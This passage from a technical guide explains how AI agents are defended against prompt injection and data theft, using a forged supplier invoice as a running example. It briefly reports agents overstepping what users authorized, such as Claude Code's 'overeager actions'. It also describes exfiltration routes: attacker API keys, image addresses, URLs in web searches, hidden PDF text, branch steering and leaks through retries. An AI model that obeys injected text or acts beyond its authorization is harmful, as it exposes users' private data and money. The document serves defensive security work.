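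Many agents need some network access to work. Developers often give them an egress allowlist, which names the destinations they may contact and blocks the rest. This is risky because a permitted destination may do more than the developers expected.

The Claude Cowork leak mentioned earlier went through such a destination. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview. Cowork's virtual machine blocked almost all outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork could not work without it. The API also accepts file uploads and stores each file in the account whose key is sent with the request. In PromptArmor's test, Claude used the simulated attacker's key to upload a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers, without needing anyone's approval.

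The network filter worked as designed. It allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist, so a filter that was harder to bypass would have allowed it too. Anthropic now recommends thinking of an allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because permitting an address permits every function available there, including uploads to other people's accounts.

Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to the API. The proxy passes only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an upload that uses an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from elsewhere. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because, from the server's side, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

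Anthropic and PromptArmor, which sells a service for monitoring AI products, agree on how the files got out. Anthropic presents the incident as a risk its engineers missed. PromptArmor says Rehberger had reported the same weakness in the Claude.ai chat service before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged the report but not fixed the problem.

#### Other weaknesses in allowlists

An allowlist can include unsafe sites. Willison reports that the default list for Antigravity's browser included `webhook.site`, where anyone who signs up can create an address and read the requests sent to it. An entry can also become unsafe after it is added. Salesforce allowed its agent's pages to load images from a domain whose registration had expired, so security researchers registered the domain and received customer data in a test. Salesforce then corrected the list and added a control on links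 to untrusted sites.

In September 2025, Willison described a test in which white text in a PDF led Notion's agent to put a client list into a web search. The search tool accepted full web addresses as well as search terms, and the attack put the data in an address. Willison suggested that Notion could close this route by limiting the tool to search terms.

The software that enforces an allowlist can also have flaws. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported in October that a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter could let data reach an unapproved server through an approved one. In November, according to PCQuest, Docker patched a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that could have disclosed users' credentials to destinations they had not approved.

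Suppose the company lets its invoice agent contact an online accounting service to look up orders. Thousands of businesses may use the service at the same address, and the thief can open an account there too. A rule that names only the address would permit an upload to the thief's account. The company could use a proxy that allows only order lookups under its own account. Having ordinary software fetch the order before the agent starts would be safer still, because the agent would then need no connection to the service.

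### Where to check each kind of output

The table lists the main kinds of output, what uses them, and where a check can prevent harm. It includes the clerk, who may act on a false answer even when every technical route is closed.

| Output | What uses it | Possible effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings or project file | An editor or development tool outside the sandbox | Runs a command with the user's permissions | Restrict the tool as tightly as the agent, and require approval for changes to files that can start programs |
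| Exported results | A spreadsheet program | Treats a supplier's text as a formula | Export the text as plain text |
| Memory note | The same agent in a later session | Repeats false information or hostile instructions | Start with a clean context, or have a person approve notes and record their source |
| Image in an answer | The reader's browser or e-mail program | Sends private data in the image's address | Display plain text, or load images only from the application's own server |
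| Link in a message | A messaging app that shows previews | Sends private data without a click | Turn off previews for the agent's messages |
| Web address to load | The agent's browsing tool | Sends data in the address or through the choice of page | Allow only exact addresses already known to be public, and limit repeat visits |
| Request to a permitted service | The service at that address | Uploads or forwards data | Check the account and the operation as well as the destination |
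| Recommendation | The clerk | Pays the wrong account | Compare the account with the one on file, and call the supplier about any change |

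## Rules that restrict an agent after it has read untrusted content

Most of the checks on the invoice agent's output apply in every session, whatever the agent has read. A company can also make the agent's permissions depend on what it has read. For example, the agent might be allowed to update supplier records until it opens an invoice, then lose that permission for the rest of the session. A tainted session is one in which the agent has read untrusted content and has fewer permissions as a result.

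### Biba's low-water-mark rule

The idea is almost fifty years old. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, a computer security researcher, proposed giving an integrity level to every object, such as a file, and to every subject, meaning a user or a program that acts for one. If i(s) is the level of subject s and i(o) is the level of object o, his low-water-mark rule works as follows:

1. When s reads o, i(s) becomes min(i(s), i(o)). The subject falls to the object's level if that level is lower than its own.
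2. The subject can then write to an object only if the object's level is at or below i(s).

Suppose the company puts its supplier records at level 2, its clerks' notes at level 1 and all invoices at level 0. The agent starts at level 2 and stays there after reading Harrow Paper's order, so it could still correct a supplier record. Then it opens the invoice and drops to level 0. It can write a draft recommendation, which is also at level 0, but it can no longer change a supplier record or a clerk's note. Reading a level 2 record afterward does not raise its level.

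The extractor that opened the invoice was offline and read-only, and the call changed nothing in the folder. But the agent had now read untrusted content, so its later actions should be trusted less. Under Biba's rule, an agent can lose most of its permissions by using a tool that only reads.

The rule does not depend on detecting an attack. A genuine invoice lowers the agent's level just as a forged one does, so the thief gains nothing by hiding the instructions better. The rule also covers memory. If the agent saves a note after reading the invoice, the note is at level 0, and a later session that loads it also falls to level 0, provided the software stores the level with the note. A developer can reduce the inconvenience by having the agent finish any work on trusted records before it opens the invoice.

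Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the clerk from approving a payment, because reading the level 0 recommendation lowers the clerk to level 0. In practice a company needs a way to raise the level of a particular fact after checking it independently, which security engineers call endorsement. Calling Harrow Paper on the number already on file to confirm the new bank account endorses only that account, not the price or anything else on the invoice.

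### Rules about combinations of capabilities

Biba's rule protects only integrity, so an agent at level 0 can still read confidential records and e-mail them to a stranger. To prevent such leaks, Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication.

Willison lists 17 products in which people had found this weakness, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But a vendor can't do this for users who combine tools themselves, and a single tool can be enough to create the weakness. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can write, as well as private repositories, and it could publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

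In another attack, researchers combined a hostile calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool that ran code on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol concludes from such cases that the risk is a property of the whole session, since users routinely connect tools from several servers at once.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, is similar to the trifecta but broader. It allows an unsupervised agent no more than two of these in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. The last condition includes deleting a file or altering a record, which the trifecta does not cover.

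In November 2025 Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked as safe one of the permitted pairs, untrusted input and the ability to change things. An agent with that pair can do harm without access to private data. For example, if an agent reads customers' comments and edits the company's public price list, a hostile comment could lead it to publish false prices. Making an exception for this pair would fix the problem, but the rule would no longer be a simple count of two.

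Source-sink analysis, the method OpenAI uses, checks only whether an outsider's text can reach a sink. It would catch the price list, but it is also the hardest rule to apply, because someone has to list every sink.

The table applies these rules to the fully isolated invoice agent, whose only output is a recommendation to a clerk.

| Rule | Result for the isolated invoice agent | What the rule overlooks |
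|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Safe from data theft, because the agent can't communicate externally | False recommendations |
| Agents Rule of Two | Acceptable, because the agent meets only two of the conditions | False recommendations, and damage by agents that have no private data |
| Source-sink analysis | At risk, if the reviewer counts the clerk as a sink | Any sink missing from the reviewer's list |
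| Low-water-mark rule | Too untrustworthy to decide a payment | Leaks of confidential data |

If the company gives the agent an e-mail tool, the agent fails all four tests. The trifecta and the Rule of Two are therefore useful for identifying which new tool makes an agent much more dangerous, but less useful for deciding whether to rely on an agent's answer.

A company can apply a combination rule by leaving a tool out when it designs the agent, or by restricting actions while the agent runs. Model Context Protocol quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested restricting actions at run time. Once a session is tainted, the software would either block any action that could send data out or require a person to approve it. The agent could then keep its e-mail tool for sessions in which it reads no invoices.

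### Information-flow labels

A running system needs to keep track of what the agent has read. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and checking them whenever the data is about to have an effect. In a simple version, each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, either public or internal. The system then works in four steps:

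1. Ordinary software labels each piece of text when it enters the agent's context, according to where it came from. The clerk's request is trusted, and an invoice is untrusted.
2. When data is combined, the result takes the lower integrity and the stricter confidentiality. Trusted text combined with untrusted text is untrusted, and public text combined with internal text is internal.
3. The context as a whole has the combined label of everything in it. Anything the model produces gets the same label, because any part of the context could have influenced it.
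4. Before each tool call, the software compares this label with the tool's policy and blocks the call if they don't match.

The integrity half of this scheme is Biba's rule with two levels. Microsoft's FIDES, a research system from 2025, applies both kinds of label to agents. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a similar system called RTBAS, which prevents untrusted information from directly driving sensitive operations. In a scheme like this, a persuasive invoice can still mislead the model, but its wording has no effect on the code that compares the labels.

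The next table traces four calls by an invoice agent that has tools for changing records. The agent's context starts as trusted and public, and the policy allows the agent to change records only while its context is trusted.

| Tool call | Decision | Context afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Read Harrow Paper's order from the company's database | Allowed | Trusted, internal |
| Mark the order as "invoice received" | Allowed, because the context is trusted | Trusted, internal |
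| Extract the text of the invoice | Allowed | Untrusted, internal |
| Change Harrow Paper's bank account | Blocked, because the context is untrusted | Untrusted, internal |

The second and fourth calls both change a record, and the software treats them differently only because the agent read an invoice between them. If the policy also requires public data for any message to an outsider, the agent cannot e-mail a supplier after the first call, even though it has not yet read anything hostile. The same policy should apply to web searches.

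Two confidentiality labels are too crude for many jobs. Harrow Paper's own order is internal, but the company can safely discuss it with Harrow Paper. A more precise label lists who may read the data. If two pieces of data have permitted readers R₁ and R₂, only people on both lists (R₁ ∩ R₂) may read the combination. The agent may send a message only if every recipient is on the resulting list. It could e-mail Harrow Paper about its order, but not after opening another supplier's invoice in the same session.

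The scheme depends on correct labels. A developer who labels the invoice folder trusted because it is on the company's own server defeats the integrity check. The clerk also can't learn from a label whether the claim about a phone call is true. The software could, however, display the recommendation with a note that it relies on text from the supplier. The isolated agent's plain "pay" doesn't include that information.

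### When labels spread too far

After the agent has read one invoice, everything it produces is untrusted. If the policy blocks every consequential action from an untrusted context, an agent whose job is reading invoices can only make recommendations. That may suit this company, but the policy rules out many useful agents.

In many tasks the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent learns the file's identifier only from the search results, which are untrusted. The same results might include a request to send a copy to someone else. The agent can't finish the task if a rule stops it from using the results at all, but a rule that lets it act on everything in them would allow the report to be stolen.

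The paper proposes SARA, a system that lets untrusted text fill in the details of an action the user has authorized but not add new actions or recipients. A separate model marks any tool output that suggests an action. The mark stays as the agent works, even if an attacker gets the same address to appear repeatedly in the session. SARA then checks calls with real effects against the user's request and the results of earlier authorized calls. In the paper's four main test settings, attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time.

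In those tests, an attack counted as successful only if it caused an unauthorized effect through a tool. A forged invoice that led the isolated invoice agent to recommend payment would therefore count as a failed attack.

Strict controls can make an agent much less useful. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compared eleven defenses with its own. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and attacks, the model Qwen3-max completed 66.3% of ordinary tasks without any defense, and 21.2% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, which tracks the origin of data through a restricted program, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 43.1% of the tasks. It was also about 13 times slower on a sample of 200 cases. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, so the size of this difference needs independent confirmation. But Wang and colleagues also found that defenses that control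 an agent's actions could triple its running costs, or refuse so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks.

A developer can limit the spread of untrusted text by starting a new session for each invoice, which keeps one supplier's text from affecting decisions about another. The developer can also have a separate model read the invoice and return only restricted results, such as an amount in digits, which keeps most of the hostile text out of the main agent's context.

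Labeling individual values is more precise than labeling the whole context. For example, the software can trust the bank account in the supplier record but not the one on the invoice. If the payment tool always takes the account from the record, the agent can recommend a payment but can't choose where the money goes. The invoice may still influence the decision to pay, so a thief might get the company to pay Harrow Paper twice. The software therefore also has to check whether the payment is due.

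### Proposed labels for MCP

Agents that connect to other people's tools need a shared way to express such labels. The existing hints in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describe a tool in general, not the particular text it returned. In March 2026, the MCP project listed five proposals for additional labels or closely related features.

| Proposal | Subject | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
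| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity labels | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | A broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal |
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal |

Engineers from GitHub and OpenAI wrote SEP-1913 after finding gaps when they ran MCP in their own products. A group including people from both companies formed to consider the proposals together. Its charter of April 20, 2026, published by Model Context Protocol, still lists SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts. The group can only make recommendations, and changes to the protocol go through a separate process.

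The charter leaves open whether a tool should be able to label each response. This matters for an e-mail search tool, because one search may return a message from a colleague and the next a message from a stranger. A label on the tool would have to cover both, so a cautious client would treat every result as untrusted. With a label on each response, the session would become tainted only when a stranger's message appeared.

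A company that runs both the tool and the client can already add its own label in the tool's `_meta` field, which holds custom information, but other clients will ignore the label. Even a standard label would have the same weakness as the existing hints, because a dishonest server could set it falsely. The client would also still have to block the later action itself.

### Limits on tool arguments

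An agent that has read untrusted content may still need to use a consequential tool. Allowing the tool by name is not enough, because an attacker can change an argument, such as the recipient of a payment, while the agent still calls the allowed tool. OpenAI compares an agent to a support worker who can give refunds. Customers sometimes deceive the worker, so ordinary software limits how much the worker can refund.

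Li and colleagues built ToolFence to set such limits for each task. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a separate model receives the user's request and a trusted description of the tools, then writes a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, what the tool may do, how many times the agent may use it and where each sensitive argument must come from. An argument may have to match the user's request exactly or come from a particular tool's output. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list.

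Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company, BillPay, and a hostile tool output leads the agent to pay the $100 to Mallory instead. The tool and amount match the user's request, but the recipient does not, so ToolFence blocks the payment. It also blocks a second payment to BillPay, because the permission covers only one. If the agent needs a tool that isn't on the list, another model decides whether to add it.

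On Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a separate test on Llama 3.3 70B, removing the argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the model that adds missing permissions had almost no effect on security, but it lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

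The researchers also collected 285 unauthorized calls and measured how many got through as they added conditions to each permission.

| What the permission checks | Unauthorized calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Tool | 89.1% |
| Tool and source of arguments | 81.1% |
| Tool, source and stage of the task | 41.4% |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 1.8% |

The size of each step depends on the mix of calls, because the researchers had themselves added repeated calls and calls made at the wrong stage to the collection. All five calls that passed every check came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so the account had come from an approved source.

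The forged Harrow Paper invoice could pass the checks in a similar way. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to pay whoever a bill names, and ToolFence checks that the recipient came from that bill. If the clerk made the same request about the forged invoice, the thief's account would pass because the invoice lists it. The company should instead require the account to come from its supplier record. It could also cap the amount at the agreed price and allow one payment per order. The company can write all of these limits without a model.

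ToolFence was weakest against attacks that spread their text over many records and lead the agent toward a harmful action in small steps. These attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time on Qwen3-max and 38.3% on Llama 3.3 70B, down from 76.3% and 82.1% without a defense. The researchers say such attacks can make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the work, so the reviewing model may grant overly broad permissions.

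### Approval by people and classifiers

When fixed rules can't decide whether an action is acceptable, the software can ask a person, but this works badly if it asks too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from about 93% in earlier figures. A high rate could mean that most requests were harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session.

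Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline during the session suggests that repeated requests make people less attentive.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action is safe and within what the user asked for. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. By Anthropic's count, it missed 116, and the testers who saw those commands stopped only six of them.

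Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports less favorable results for an earlier version. The classifier missed about 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude did more than the user had authorized, with no attacker involved. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For instance, asking Claude to "clean up the PR" does not authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

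Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, reports a miss rate of 81% in a separate test of 128 ambiguous permission requests. It attributes some of the misses to file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a classifier check.

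Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent evidence. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before testing, and the helper steals data. Running a package's setup program is normal, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent the theft.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or the agent's explanations. A hostile file therefore can't influence it directly, but the classifier also can't distinguish a tool-call argument found in a trusted record from one found in a stranger's file. Anthropic accepts this limitation to make the classifier more resistant to injection. Information-flow labels could identify untrusted sources without exposing the classifier to hostile text, because a label such as "untrusted" contains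 none of the attacker's words.

#### Approval requests that misstate the action

A careful person can still approve the wrong action if the approval request is inaccurate. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported a flaw involving symbolic links in six coding assistants. In several, the request named a harmless file in the project, but the change went to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning had identified the real file, but the request showed only the harmless name. Windsurf changed the file before the user answered, so rejecting the change could only undo it.

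Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not released fixes when Wiz published its findings. Anthropic at first rejected the report, arguing that the user had agreed to trust the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent means little if the request conceals which file will change. Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about such links nine days before receiving the report.

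The invoice clerk needs accurate requests too. If the model writes the request, the thief's hidden text can influence what it says, and the clerk may read only that Harrow Paper's bank details are confirmed. Ordinary software should write the request instead, showing both accounts and stating that the new one came from the supplier's PDF. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions than to routine ones. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. If the software asks the clerk only about changed accounts and unusual amounts, the clerk is more likely to notice the forged invoice and call Harrow Paper.

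## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The rules for a tainted session apply after an agent has read an invoice. A company can instead keep invoices away from the agent that has the tools. It gives each invoice to a quarantined reader, a separate model that has no tools and can return only restricted results, such as an amount or a date. The agent plans and acts without seeing the invoice. The hidden sentences on the forged Harrow Paper invoice may still mislead the reader, but the reader can't send e-mail or change a record, and it can't pass the sentences on in a field that accepts only an amount.

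### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this separation for assistants that handle private data. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text without tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any time. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and moves data between the two models. If the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the system works as follows:

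1. The privileged model requests the e-mail. The controller fetches it and stores the text as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model and stores its summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

The privileged model receives the names of the variables but not the text they stand for. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

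The design protects the plan but not the data that the plan uses. Researchers at Google DeepMind made this criticism, and Willison (2025) accepts it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the researchers' example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Hostile text in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document there.

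### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to fix this problem and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs. Suppose the company gives its invoice agent a payment tool. The plan for Harrow Paper's invoice might look like this:

```python
text = extract_text("harrow_invoice.pdf")
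bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and bank account", text, Bill)
order = get_open_order("Harrow Paper")
if bill.amount == order.price:
    pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
else:
    hold("The amount differs from the order")
```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen the invoice, so hidden text can't add a line.
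2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, extracts the invoice's text and stores it in a variable that the privileged model can't read.
3. The quarantined model fills in `bill` according to a schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the label on `bill.account` shows that it came from the invoice.
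5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

A policy for `pay` could require the account to come from the company's supplier record. The account in this program came from the invoice, so the interpreter would block the payment or ask the clerk to approve it.

Willison also notes a benefit for confidentiality. Reading a document is easier than writing a plan, so the company could run a small quarantined model on its own computer and never send the invoices to the provider of the larger privileged model.

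CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a plan that is bound to fail may run for a long time before failing. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) check the whole plan before it starts. Their software maps the program's possible paths and tests them against rules about order, such as a rule that an approval must come before a computer is cut off from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the software shows it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The invoice company could use such a rule to require a call to the supplier before any change of account. The method simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

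### Results on AgentDojo

Several research groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare it with their own systems. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports tests on the 16 banking tasks with CaMeL's policies off and on. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run on the full benchmark. The table adds the earlier figures from Li and colleagues, who also tested an agent with no defense.

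| Source | Model | Setup | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | No defense | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
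| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| *SecureClaw* | Not stated here | CaMeL | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |

Even with its policies off, CaMeL keeps the two models apart, and this separation stops most of these attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never include. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but also blocked actions that many of the tasks required.

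*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. The reruns support the claim about attacks but not the one about task performance. However, they included only 16 banking tasks, so their completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 points in either direction, and all three groups were testing a competitor. In real use, a clerk could also approve some of the blocked calls, though this would mean more interruptions.

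#### Gaps in the labels

Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels. For example, if a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter may treat the result as trusted. The interpreter also mishandles branches that depend on a secret. It marks the variables that the chosen branch changes as secret, but a variable that only the skipped branch would have changed keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret.

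The researchers built their own system, Randori, on a small programming language and proved mathematically that its labels follow every such flow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise recommends replacing restricted Python with a language designed for security. The models that write the plans would be less familiar with such a language, and Garby and colleagues report that this put Randori at a disadvantage.

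### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text away from decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
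|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, and software or another model combines the results | Falsify the result for its own document |
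| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted text only through variable names | Change the value of a variable |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion, such as a database search |

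In one example of map-reduce, a user asks an agent to find the files that contain this month's invoices and e-mail the information to the accounts department. A hostile file could cause an ordinary agent to send other private files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and returns only whether it contains an invoice. A hostile file can still end up in the e-mail, but an attacker could achieve the same result by submitting a real invoice. The protection fails if the model that writes the e-mail opens the selected files, so ordinary software should attach them.

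Each pattern makes some tasks impossible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

### How much an attacker can pass through a restricted result

As with Lampson's bill, a choice among k values carries at most log₂ k bits. If a result has several independent fields, their bits add up. The table assumes that free text can use the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard.

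| Result | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay" or "hold" | 2 | 1 |
| Amount up to $100,000.00, in cents | 10,000,000 | 23.3 |
| Date within a 90-day period | 90 | 6.5 |
| One of 200 approved suppliers | 200 | 7.6 |
| Amount, date and supplier together | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 37.4 |
| 200 characters of free text | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 |

An amount, a date and a supplier together carry about as much information as six characters of text, far too little to hold the thief's two sentences. The main agent receives them as a number, a date and a name from a list, none of which it could follow as an instruction. If ordinary software checks the types and rejects any value that doesn't match, the reading model can't pass on an injection, even if the invoice has completely compromised it.

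The types don't guarantee that the values are correct. If the invoice is for $1,840 and the reader returns $2,300, the software will accept the result because it is a valid amount. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for agents that write code. Before any of the code runs, a compiler checks that it will produce the declared type of result. But ordinary types control only the shape of an action, so LACUNA needs a second check to control which files, tools and data the code may use. Neither check could establish whether an amount was correct.

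A single false bit can do serious harm, so the number of bits an attacker can communicate doesn't measure how much the company can lose. Suppose the schema includes a yes-or-no field for whether the supplier's new bank account has been confirmed. The forged invoice includes a claim that a phone call confirmed the account, so the reader outputs "yes" and the program recommends payment instead of holding the invoice. If the company follows the recommendation, the thief gets $2,300.

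*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a similar attack, branch steering, against agents that operate a computer through its screen. The attacker can't add a step to the agent's plan, but can use a fake button to lead the agent down a dangerous path that the plan already contains.

This weakness affects rules that make exceptions for small values. Garby and colleagues note that Microsoft's FIDES has an option that lets yes-or-no answers and choices from short lists pass a policy, on the grounds that their influence is limited. FIDES's developers left the option off in their tests. The exception is reasonable when an answer affects only how an agent sorts its files, but not when it determines a payment.

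The invoice company should therefore have the reader return only the printed account number, which software can check against the supplier record as before. It should not have the reader report whether an account has been confirmed, because an invoice can't establish that. The thief controls the number the reader returns, but a different number only causes a hold, and the number on file sends the money to Harrow Paper.

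The number of bits matters more for confidentiality. If a misled reader had access to private data and an outsider could see its results, 37 bits would be enough to leak a ten-digit account number, which takes about 33. Even a one-bit result can leak a secret if the process is repeated. CaMeL's original version retries a plan when it fails, and Garby and colleagues point out that whether a policy blocks the plan can depend on a secret. An attacker who learned the outcome of 34 suitable retries could work out a ten-digit number. The company can avoid most of this risk by giving the reader one invoice at a time and no other private data.

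### Free text

Many useful results can't be expressed as a number, a date or a short list. If the clerk wants to know what an invoice was for, the reading model has to return a description. A length limit offers only limited protection, because a planted message such as "Bank details confirmed by phone" is only 31 characters long.

CaMeL can carry such a description in a variable without showing it to the privileged model, but the text eventually reaches someone. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to a manager. A hostile calendar entry can rewrite the message, though it can't change the recipient. Willison describes a summary that tells the user to copy a string of encoded private data into a website to get a funny picture. A user who does this leaks the data even though the two models remain separate.

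Later designs have not solved this problem. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which checks an agent's requests to websites and MCP tools, but leaves open how to check the meaning of free text inside a valid request. The invoice company could leave free text out of the reader's results and let the clerk open the PDF when they need a description.

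### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

A privileged model that plans without seeing any documents has to guess what they will contain. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by e-mail. If Bob's e-mail links to a shared document with the details, a plan that covers only e-mail and booking can't open it. If it was written quickly, the same plan may also search for any message from "Bob" and book whatever an impostor recommends.

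If a developer loosens the plan, the attacker may regain control. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools. With the policies off, an attacker could use the file to choose which tools the program called, without changing the program.

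In another task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill as a file directs. Randori lets a plan accept particular untrusted values if the plan is written to do so before the agent reads anything. With this option, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks on both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.7-plus, compared with 62.5% on Qwen3.7-plus without it. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as the file directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers regard this case as outside the attacks they aimed to prevent.

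The user has authorized the agent to take the recipient from the file, so labels and separation can't help it distinguish an honest bill from a forged one. The company has to withdraw that permission. Wang and colleagues observe that agents often have good reason to follow a document, such as a project's configuration file. For those tasks, someone has to decide in advance which of the agent's choices may depend on the document.

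### Reports from other agents

In some systems, a main agent delegates parts of its work to sub-agents. Anthropic notes that sub-agents can isolate untrusted content by returning structured facts instead of raw text. However, the main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than ordinary tool output because the report comes from the company's own system. An attacker who misleads the sub-agent can exploit that trust.

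The invoice reader might return a paragraph ending "Bank details verified; recommend payment." The reader has only repeated the thief's claim, but the main agent may treat it as the reader's own finding. Jing and colleagues warn against treating messages between agents as trusted reasoning by default. In a multi-agent system, one misled agent can pass hostile instructions to others, which may summarize them or save them in shared memory.

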